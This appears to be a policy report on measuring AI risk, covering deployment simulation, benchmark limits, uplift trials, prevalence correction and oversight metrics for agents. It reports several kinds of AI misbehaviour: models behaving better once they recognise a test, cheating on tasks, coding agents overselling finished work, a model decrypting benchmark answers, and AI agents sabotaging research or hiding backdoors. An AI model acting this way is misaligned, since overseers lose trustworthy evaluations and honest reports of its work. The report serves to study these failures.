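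To find out where the errors came from, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. This one didn't, and the mismatch explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production system, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI says it has since fixed a difference between the simulation and the production system that it suspects was the main cause.

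Another source of error will be harder to remove. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it did between one model and the next. Some of this may reflect OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions, and some may reflect what people were asking about. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger difference between groups of users, with coding agents seriously overselling their work in 1.8% of sessions in a public collection and 0.1% at Zhang's own organisation. A forecast for a model is therefore specific to a particular set of users in a particular month.

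### Rare failures, agents and outside researchers

Deployment simulation can't reliably find failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of a million. In a service with 500 million conversations a month, it would occur about 50 times each month. Sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards would help, but only if the developer can guess which ones are risky.

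The forecasts also don't measure severity. Using a browser as a calculator and producing sexual content involving a child each count as one bad reply. To estimate the risk, an overseer would have to weight each behaviour by its severity, and the total would depend heavily on those weights.

Step 3, the search for new misbehaviour, would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This was the only new kind of dishonest behaviour that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT in that period, and it was fairly common, which made it easier to find.

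Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions change their environment. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on files or websites that have since changed. Running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using the original session and a copy of the code from that time. They then had a third model try to tell real sessions from simulated ones. When the simulating model had these aids, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, it made that mistake only 11.6% of the time.

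When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, which suggests that the simulated tools are realistic. This is weaker evidence that the method can predict the behaviour of a new model, which may act differently from the old one and make tool calls that have no recorded response. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI later used the method on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for the Astra system card and found about half as many serious warning signs as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

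Outsiders don't have the private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance and surprisingly good for data that old, but too weak a basis for a regulator to delay a release. For the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

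Public data is especially useful because anyone can run the same conversations through every company's models. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies and had one of OpenAI's models judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented scenarios to look for serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving the people in charge. The two methods ranked these 11 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

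This could mean that everyday lapses are a good guide to serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday lapses too. In that case, the agreement would be little evidence about the serious failures that Petri was built to find. The second explanation seems at least as likely, for the same reason that falls on the stairs were such a poor guide to explosions at BP. Newer models are probably also better at most things, which alone would make two rankings of old and new models more alike.

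### When the model recognises the test

Using test results to predict what happens after release assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with a customer. Models have become very good at telling the two apart. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

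Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, and both are different from acting on it. Only the last one distorts the score. Suppose that a model notices the test in 90% of runs and then always behaves well, but misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it notices nothing. The tester will see

*0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 10% = 1%*

Suppose a model fails in 10% of runs in real use, where nothing looks like a test, but never fails when it notices a test. If the next version noticed the test in 99% of runs, the measured failure rate would fall to 0.1% without any change in how the model treats customers. A low failure rate is therefore weaker evidence when a model is good at spotting tests, and an improvement between versions may be partly due to the model getting better at spotting them.

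There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that invited cheating, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). peralice calls the results very tentative, as they come from a couple of days' work on a single task. According to a speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic researchers had earlier suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more.

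Safety tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. In the tests, an agent encountered a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in the middle of a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

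Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for substantially improved the results, and giving them a false purpose made the results substantially worse. The reason may be that a model that thinks it is in a coding contest continues despite a warning so that it can finish the task. Subtracting a fixed amount from a safety score therefore can't correct for the model's awareness of being tested, because even the direction of the error depends on what the model believes the tester wants.

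Developers mostly report how often their models recognise a test, which is easier to measure than how that recognition changes behaviour. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the model could identify most tests but seldom mentioned it. Searching the model's reasoning for remarks about tests will therefore miss many cases. For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also looked at internal signals and found many audit transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to shape what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without the size and direction of the effect, readers know that the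 score is doubtful but cannot adjust it.

Replayed conversations avoid most of the problem of models recognising tests, because they look like real use. But testing for dangers that rarely come up in real conversations still requires invented scenarios, which models recognise most easily.

Astra's score of zero does not rule out failures. By the rule of three, no failures in 100 runs would still be compatible with a failure rate of 3%, even before allowing for the model's awareness of being tested or for differences between the test and real work. OpenAI seems to have seen the risk of overselling the result. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Tests built from real incidents still seem useful. In an account of an earlier model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI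 reports that progress on such tests led to safer behaviour in production. Astra's fall from 48% to zero is good evidence that OpenAI has dealt with something close to the failure it saw in July, but much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

### One try, many tries and leaked answers

Capability benchmarks measure how well a model does a task, so they matter for safety wherever a mistake could hurt someone. Most report the share of questions the model gets right. A score of 97% could mean that the model always fails on the same 3% of questions, or that it has a 3% chance of failing on any question. A hospital can work around the first kind of failure by not using the model for tasks it can't do, but the second kind is harder to manage. If a job has 20 steps, each with an independent 3% chance of error, the model finishes without a mistake only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

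Two models can both score 97% when asked each question once, even if one always fails on the same 3% of questions and the other fails on every question 3% of the time, independently on each try. A tester can tell them apart by asking each question several times and giving credit only when every answer is right. With five tries per question, the first model would still score 97%, while the second would score about 86% (0.97⁵). A buyer who needs reliability should therefore ask for the score over repeated tries.

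A score can also be too high because the answers have leaked. Papers, blog posts and public code repositories quote benchmark questions, and a model with web access can come across them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs of BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. This took real ability, but the score is supposed to measure the ability to find facts online.

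Even an honest and consistent score may not give an organisation the information it needs. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) ask of an "11% hallucination rate" what it is 11% of, for whom, and under what conditions. A benchmark records that a model invented a court case but not whether a lawyer checked the case before filing it, which largely determines the harm. Schwartz and Waters want large trials in which ordinary people use AI systems for realistic tasks and describe what they did with the results. Their paper is a plan for such a programme, and the planned sandbox would still use stand-in tasks for the most dangerous subjects.

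### From capability scores to harm by people

Some of the most serious harms that worry governments come from people acting with a model's help. A model that gives someone instructions for breaking into a power company's network may be working perfectly. A benchmark can test whether the model gives the right answer, but the risk depends on whether that answer lets someone break into a network they couldn't have broken into before.

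A randomized trial can directly measure how much an AI model helps novices. Researchers give half the novices the model and the other half only ordinary internet access, then set both groups the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. The difference in success between the groups is the help the model gave, often called "uplift". It reflects much that a benchmark leaves out, such as whether novices know what to ask, notice wrong answers, and can physically carry out the right ones. A model could beat specialists on a written test and still be of little use to a beginner who lacks the manual skill to handle samples. It could also help beginners more than its score suggests, if they mostly lacked patience or someone to explain an error message.

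These trials have to be large when few people succeed. Suppose 5% of novices can do the task alone and the model doubles this to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, researchers need about 430 people in each group:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430*

A trial with 50 people in each group would probably find no significant difference, and a careless reader would report that the model gives no help. An easier task needs fewer people but is less like what people would do in practice. By the time a large trial is finished, companies may have released a better model.

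Benchmarks are cheap by comparison, so risk modellers try to convert their scores into estimates of harm. A simple model for cyberattacks would look like this:

*expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

The modeller breaks an attack into steps and shows experts which benchmark tasks a model can solve. The experts then estimate how much a model of that ability would raise the chance of success at each step. The result is at least in units an overseer can use, such as dollars or deaths, and the experts have to state their assumptions.

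The weakest link is between the score and the chance of success. OpenAI's study is a rare test of such a link against real outcomes. For each kind of content, Williams and colleagues fitted a line to the Challenging Prompts scores and real rates of three earlier models, then used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. For harassment, violence and self-harm, the predictions were within a factor of 1.4 of the real rates. For help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 had a perfect test score and a predicted rate of 0.7 bad replies per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4, or 16 times as high. For extremism, the real rate was more than 40 times the predicted rate.

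Three points are very few for fitting a line, and another method might have predicted better. But this case was easy in other ways, because the test and the outcome concerned the same behaviour in the same family of models, and there were thousands of real conversations to count. Experts who estimate the chance of an engineered epidemic have no outcomes to fit and will get little feedback on whether they were right. Their errors also multiply. If an attack has four steps and each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 3, the product could be off by a factor of 81. Even if the errors are independent and partly cancel, an error of a factor of 9 would not be surprising.

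Benchmarks also provide no information about the number of attempts at misuse, which depends on how many people want to do harm, whether they think of using AI, and whether the company's safeguards stop them. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A benchmark score from the day of release becomes outdated once someone builds a better tool around the same model.

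A rising score on a test of a dangerous skill is a reason to investigate further, and a low score on a demanding test is some reassurance that the model can't yet help much. Scores are least useful once a model answers nearly every question correctly, because they can hardly rise further even if the help it gives novices keeps growing.

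## Measurements taken from live use

Once a model is in use, the company that runs it can count what happens instead of forecasting it. Few others can, because the conversations are private and the company holds the logs. Companies publish usage volumes, enforcement counts and prevalence estimates from those logs. Prevalence estimates come closest to measuring risk per use, but a carelessly made one can be nearly three times too high even when the grader seems very accurate.

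### Bans and reports

The ban totals at the start of this report rose from 20,000 to 40,000 in one quarter. Any of the causes listed in the last three rows below would produce that increase.

| | Users | Share who misuse the system | Share of those caught | Banned | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 10 million | 0.5% | 40% | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Next quarter, with more users | 20 million | 0.5% | 40% | 40,000 | 60,000 |
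| Next quarter, with more misuse | 10 million | 1% | 40% | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Next quarter, with better detection | 10 million | 0.5% | 80% | 40,000 | 10,000 |

The public has more reason to worry about the last column than about the total. The last column doubles if use or misuse grows and falls by two thirds if detection improves. Reports to the police or a child-protection agency are ambiguous in the same way as the total.

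The company could usually tell these cases apart by running its old detector on the new quarter's traffic. If the old detector would have banned 20,000 accounts, the whole increase is due to the new detector. If it would have banned 40,000, the company could use the number of users to tell whether growth or a higher rate of misuse was responsible. Publishing the old detector's count beside each ban total would take little work and make the totals much easier to interpret.

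Detection also depends on what a company decides to look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or psychological distress, so the company didn't see how often disturbing conversations were happening. An enforcement report from that period could have shown almost no such cases while people were coming to harm.

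Staffing can limit the count too. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it reviews. If a team can close 1,000 cases a week, its weekly count will stay near 1,000 whether 2,000 or 20,000 cases are waiting. Enforcement counts also omit cases where a company should have acted and didn't, such as the failures to alert parents of suicidal teenagers that Chakarian reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026).

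### From flags to prevalence

To estimate prevalence, a company draws a random sample of conversations, has a person or an AI model grade each one, and divides the number flagged by the number graded. The sample has to be random because conversations that users complained about will contain far more problems than the rest. It also has to be large, because a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 2,000 would turn up only once or twice in 3,000. Companies therefore mostly use models as graders, as OpenAI did when it checked its forecasts against ChatGPT traffic.

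Suppose that a behaviour really does occur in 0.05% of conversations. The grader catches 90% of these cases, which is its sensitivity. It correctly passes 99.9% of all other conversations, which is its specificity, and so wrongly flags 0.1% of them. This is what happens in a sample of a million:

| | Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| Behaviour absent | 999,500 | about 1,000 | about 998,500 |
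| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,450 | about 998,550 |

The measured rate is 0.145%, nearly three times the true rate, and only about 31% of flagged conversations are real cases. The grader rarely flags a harmless conversation, but harmless conversations outnumber real cases 2,000 to one.

If the company knows how often its grader errs, it can undo the damage. The measured rate *q* is made up of real cases caught and harmless ones wrongly flagged:

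*q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)*

Solving for the true prevalence *p* gives

*p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

and with the numbers above

*p = (0.00145 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00045 ÷ 0.899 ≈ 0.0005*

which is the 0.05% we started with.

Without the correction, trends are also misleading. If the behaviour became half as common, the measured rate would fall by only about 16%, from 0.145% to 0.122%. False flags don't cancel out when one year's figure is divided by another's, as a constant reporting rate would, because they are added to the count instead of multiplying it.

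Errors in the false-flag rate distort the corrected prevalence most. A company that believed its grader wrongly flagged 0.12% of harmless conversations, when the real figure was 0.1%, would calculate a prevalence of 0.028%. If it believed the rate was 0.08%, it would calculate 0.072%. To estimate the rate to within 0.02 percentage points, it would need about 96,000 conversations that people had already judged harmless. Errors in sensitivity matter less here. Assuming 80% instead of 90% gives a prevalence of 0.056%.

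It is cheaper to have people read the flagged conversations. They would read 1,450 and confirm 450, and dividing 450 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives 500 in a million. This method doesn't require the false-flag rate, but it does require the sensitivity, which is hard to measure because the 50 missed cases are scattered among nearly a million unflagged conversations. A company will probably measure sensitivity on cases it already knows about, which may be easier to detect.

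Random variation alone gives a 95% interval around the corrected estimate of about 0.04% to 0.06% with a million conversations, and about 0.02% to 0.08% with 100,000. These intervals hold only if the company knows its grader's error rates exactly, which it never does, so a published error bar that covers only sampling is too narrow.

### Distress among ChatGPT users

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published by OpenAI on 27 October 2025, contains the best-known prevalence figures for a chatbot. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that with more than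 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the other two groups.

OpenAI was fairly open about how uncertain the figures are. It called them an initial analysis, warned that small differences in method could change the numbers significantly, and said that they might "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed. In a footnote, it compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. But the announcement doesn't include the detector's error rates, so readers can't correct for this themselves.

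The error rates matter especially for figures about users, because each user sends many messages. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000 and a typical user sends 100 messages a week, about 0.1% of users would receive a false flag each week, which is more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI may well have guarded against this, for instance by requiring several signs before counting someone. Its figures for messages are lower, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent. The suicide figure for messages includes implicit signs and the one for users doesn't, so those two figures aren't directly comparable.

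Even an accurate figure of this kind would measure distress among ChatGPT's users, not harm that ChatGPT causes. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal. If ChatGPT became known as a good place to talk about suicidal thoughts, more people who have them would use it, and the prevalence would rise even if every one of them were better off for it. Emotional attachment is a partial exception, since the product can create it.

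The share of poor responses in these conversations is a closer measure of harm. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced this share by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October. The table compares the reductions in live use with results from two kinds of test on difficult conversations. The percentages for the automated tests are calculated from OpenAI's scores.

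| Topic | Fall in poor responses in live use | Fall in automated tests | Fall as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% (from 73% poor to 8%) | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

The responses improved in every column. The clinicians compared GPT-5 with an older model, so their column can't be used to check the size of the improvements in the other two. They also agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of judgements. If experts disagree that often about what a bad response is, there is no very exact standard for judging any grader.

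For live use, OpenAI published only the percentage reduction in poor responses, not how common they were before or after. Suppose that 100 million messages include 50,000 with signs of suicidal thoughts. If 10% of the responses to those messages used to be poor, a 65% reduction takes the number from 5,000 to 1,750. If 1% were poor, it takes the number from 500 to 175. An overseer would want to know which is closer to the truth. "Poor" here means any response that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, so leaving out a helpline number and helping someone write a suicide note could each count as one poor response.

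OpenAI has not published a comparable set of estimates since. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new prevalence figures. If the old rates still held, the number of people showing signs of suicidal planning would have grown from 1.2 million to 1.35 million purely because ChatGPT had more users. Later results have mostly come from tests. OpenAI reported that a feature for carrying safety context between conversations improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant. Transluce, an independent research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model variants. In August 2026 it reported that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. These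 tests are useful for checking the quality of responses, but they can't measure how often such conversations occur.

A poor response also doesn't always hurt someone. OpenAI has tried to get closer to measuring harm by having AI judges search millions of conversations for failures and describe the apparent effect on the user. Sometimes the judges detected a slight change in the user's tone, and sometimes the user seemed not to have noticed anything wrong. This method could catch harms that a list of forbidden behaviours would miss, but it still relies on a model's guess from a transcript, which doesn't show what the person did after the conversation.

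### What social media companies already report

Social media companies faced the same choice of numbers years earlier. At first they mostly published how many posts they had removed, a count with all the faults of a ban total. Meta and YouTube later added estimates of how many views, out of every 10,000, went to content that broke their rules. Views are a better unit than posts because a post that nobody saw did little damage. A platform that removes 1,000 violent videos before anyone watches them reports the same number of removals as one that removes 1,000 after a million people have watched, but its share of violating views is much lower.

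Views are a less useful unit for chatbots, where a reply usually has one reader. Outside researchers can collect public posts to check whether a platform's estimate is plausible, but they have no such sample of private conversations.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, goes further by requiring companies that moderate content automatically to publish indicators of their systems' accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, must break these down by official language. This is sensible because a filter that works well in English and badly in Maltese can still have a good average.

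An "error rate" can mean several things. Suppose a platform's filter removes a million posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses half of those. Its error rate is 2.5% of all removals or 50% of appeals. The real share of wrongful removals could be higher than 2.5%, since many people never appeal, and none of these figures includes the harmful posts that the filter missed. A regulator needs the filter's sensitivity and specificity to correct a prevalence estimate, and can't calculate either from reversals on appeal.

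The Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for independent yearly audits. An auditor can check whether a company drew its sample properly and did the arithmetic right, which no one outside OpenAI can do for its figures on distress. But Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality unless the incentives are right. Confirming one platform's 2.5% and another's 50% also doesn't make the two figures comparable.

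### What agents do and who watches them

It is hard to choose a unit of exposure for agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two units. For Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic measured how long Claude works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The company can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session when customers build their own agents on its models, so for those agents it counted individual tool calls, such as running code or sending an email.

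Half of all Claude Code turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026. The length of these longest turns is an imperfect measure of exposure, because a faster model does the same work in a shorter turn and many cautious new users can lower the figure. New users may partly explain why it fell somewhat after mid-January, while the user base was doubling.

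The figures on oversight are harder to interpret, because experienced users give Claude Code more freedom but also interrupt it more. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. The greater freedom could mean that people pay less attention, but Anthropic's explanation is that they stop approving every step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something goes wrong. This seems plausible, although Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also be giving Claude harder jobs that need more correction. About 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, so the interruption rate isn't a clean measure of people catching dangerous mistakes.

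Among nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, 80% came from agents that appeared to have some kind of safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was, so the true share with human involvement is probably below 73%. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than for the simplest (87%), even though mistakes in complex tasks might be harder to spot.

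Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. That is reassuring for a single call but less so for a long job. If an agent makes 100 calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that at least one of them is comes to 55%. (Irreversible actions surely bunch together in certain kinds of work, so the real figure for a typical job is lower, and most of them are probably no worse than an email to a customer.)

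Anthropic also had Claude score the risk of each action from 1 to 10, where 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences and 10 means that it could do substantial harm. The score mostly measures the severity of a mistake and reflects little about its likelihood. The highest-scoring group of actions, at 6.0, involved building hidden ways to steal access keys, and Anthropic suspects that many of these actions were security tests. A regulator who treated the score as a measure of harm could worry most about the companies that test their systems most rigorously.

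Anthropic argues against rules that would make people approve every action an agent takes. It sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this position, but the argument is sound with regard to the numbers. Under such a rule, the approval rate would be close to 100%, and many approvals would come from people who clicked without reading.

A government can also study agents without a provider's logs by looking at the tools developers publish for them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools built on the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Some tools only let an agent read or analyse data, while "action" tools let it change something, for example by editing a file or making a payment. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools grew from 27% to 65% of downloads.

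Total downloads grew far more than that, from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so even an unchanged share would have meant an enormous rise in what agents could do. Stein says the study doesn't measure risk directly. A download is an installation, and the developer may then use the tool 10,000 times or never. The tools come bundled in small programs called servers. Download figures existed for only about a fifth of the servers, and the analysis treats each installation as one use of every tool in the bundle.

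These numbers are most useful for deciding where to look. Servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, which is a good reason for a financial regulator to start asking banks about agents. The method may not stay useful for long, because general-purpose tools are becoming more common. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but a tool for operating a web browser could be used for almost anything. If agents begin to write their own tools when they need them, those tools won't be available to download.

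### When the agents do AI research

AI companies may be the users with the most autonomous agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for the automation of AI research. It focuses mainly on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Five of the metrics come from capability and misalignment tests, efficiency trends and staff surveys. The table sorts the other nine along with the measurements from Anthropic and Stein.

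| What the number describes | Already measured | Proposed for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Length of turns; tool calls by industry; downloads of action tools | Use of AI in high-stakes decisions; computing power by activity; computing's share of research spending |
| Oversight | Automatic approvals; interruptions; human involvement | Researchers' time; number of researchers; lists of what AI may do unreviewed; share of planted sabotage that monitors catch |
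| Harm, or something near it | Irreversible actions (possible severity only) | Defects in AI-made work; attempts by AI to subvert the research |

Defects are the measurement closest to harm, but a raw count of them rises with the amount of checking. A company that went from reviewing a tenth of its AI-written code to reviewing half would find about five times as many defects in code of the same quality. Chan and colleagues deal with this by sampling outputs at random, reporting the proportion with defects, and separating the results by how much review each output received. They would also record whether each defect was found before or after the work went into use. Even so, a company's checks may be better at finding human mistakes than AI mistakes.

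Attempts at subversion, such as sabotaging an experiment or hiding a backdoor in code, are mostly informative near misses. But an AI system that attempts subversion may also try to avoid detection. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the metrics in combination, which helps here. If monitors catch 60% of the sabotage that a company plants as an exercise, and they also catch 30 real attempts, the company can estimate that there were about 50 real attempts in total. This is the same correction as for the grader, but without the adjustment for false flags. It assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones, which is doubtful, so 50 is probably a minimum.

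For governments, Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide totals, and name four promising candidates: AI use in high-stakes decisions, the distribution of computing power, computing's share of spending, and subversion attempts. Only the count of subversion attempts comes close to measuring harm. The other three measure how far automation has gone, which can be high or low regardless of how good a company's oversight is. They are still useful because a rise in defects means something different at a company where AI does a tenth of the work than at one where it does nine tenths. A company that feared intervention might understate its figures, and Chan and colleagues suggest having independent organisations help corroborate them.

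### Usage data as a denominator

Usage volumes matter for AI models as mileage does for self-driving cars, because an agency needs them to turn incident counts into rates. If two developers each report five incidents, but one ran 10 million agent hours and the other a billion, their rates are 0.5 and 0.005 incidents per million hours.

A single total is often too coarse, however. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines, the rate should be calculated per conversation about medicines. Dividing by all conversations would let a company lower its rate by attracting people who want help with homework. Stein and colleagues therefore suggest that governments ask for usage by industry, region and intended purpose, and for data on how much applications use tools. As a precedent outside AI, they cite Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies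 and since 2017 has had the legal power to make businesses supply figures.

The obvious objection to measuring live use is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and they don't expect a government to count those conversations. A person or a model has to read a conversation to know that it was about medicines. Even a table of totals can expose people if it is detailed enough, since all the conversations about HIV medication in a small town may come from one household.

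The objection is strong against handing conversations to the state, but it has little force against collecting most of the data a denominator requires. A monthly total of conversations or agent hours reveals nothing anyone said, and companies already count such things for billing. To break usage down by purpose, a company can use a model to sort conversations on its own systems, then release only totals for large groups. Anthropic did roughly this in its study of agents. Stein and colleagues also mention conversations that users choose to donate, though those users are unlikely to be typical. Transluce's evaluation shows that outsiders can get some of the benefit without the raw text, since OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised insights into how people talk to their chatbots about mental health.

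Protecting privacy means losing some information. Anthropic leaves out any group of actions that too few customers share, and its researchers can't read the underlying data to check Claude's classifications. Leaving out small groups removes rare uses, some of which could be dangerous. That is acceptable in a denominator, which is meant to describe ordinary use, but a table of totals can't replace a search for rare, severe misuse.

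Companies have reason to resist publishing usage by industry, because it would show competitors where their customers are. Reporting it confidentially to a regulator would avoid that, but Stein and colleagues caution that full confidentiality in other industries has allowed conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. A reasonable compromise would be to publish overall usage totals and keep the breakdowns confidential. California, New York, Illinois and anyone else could then calculate at least a crude incident rate by dividing the number of incidents reported to those states, which are about to start collecting reports, by total usage.

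## What happened to government performance measures when they carried consequences

Governments have so far attached few rewards or penalties to the numbers that AI companies report, so nobody knows from experience how reliable those numbers would remain if they carried consequences. The closest evidence comes from public services, where governments have fired hospital managers over waiting times and published rankings of ambulance services. Researchers have studied what happened to both the services and the reported numbers.

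### Why pressure might spoil a number

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about attempts to control inflation through the money supply, claimed that a statistical relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes" (as quoted in Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). The popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later and stronger paraphrase. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued in the 1970s that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This is broader than Goodhart's claim about how informative the number remains, because Campbell adds that the service itself may get worse.

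Nobody has to lie for this to happen. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a hospital manager puts effort *t₁* into shortening waits, which the government rewards at rate *α*, and effort *t₂* into follow-up care, which it can't measure. The manager's payoff is

*αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂)*

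where *C* is the personal cost of the effort. Some work is its own reward, so a manager without a bonus still does some of both. If an hour costs the same on either task, moving it from follow-up care to waits costs nothing and earns *α*, so even a tiny bonus draws all the effort away from follow-up care. More generally, raising the bonus changes the unrewarded effort by

*dt₂/dα = −C₁₂ ÷ (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)*

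*C₁₂* is how much harder work on one task makes further work on the other, and *C₁₁* and *C₂₂* are how fast each task gets harder as more work goes into it. The denominator is positive as long as extra effort gets steadily more tiring. If the tasks compete for the same hours, *C₁₂* is positive and follow-up care suffers. If work on one makes the other easier, as a better booking system might, *C₁₂* is negative and both improve. If the neglected task is valuable enough, the best bonus can be zero. In theory, then, whether a target does damage depends on how the tasks affect each other, which someone has to find out by studying the work.

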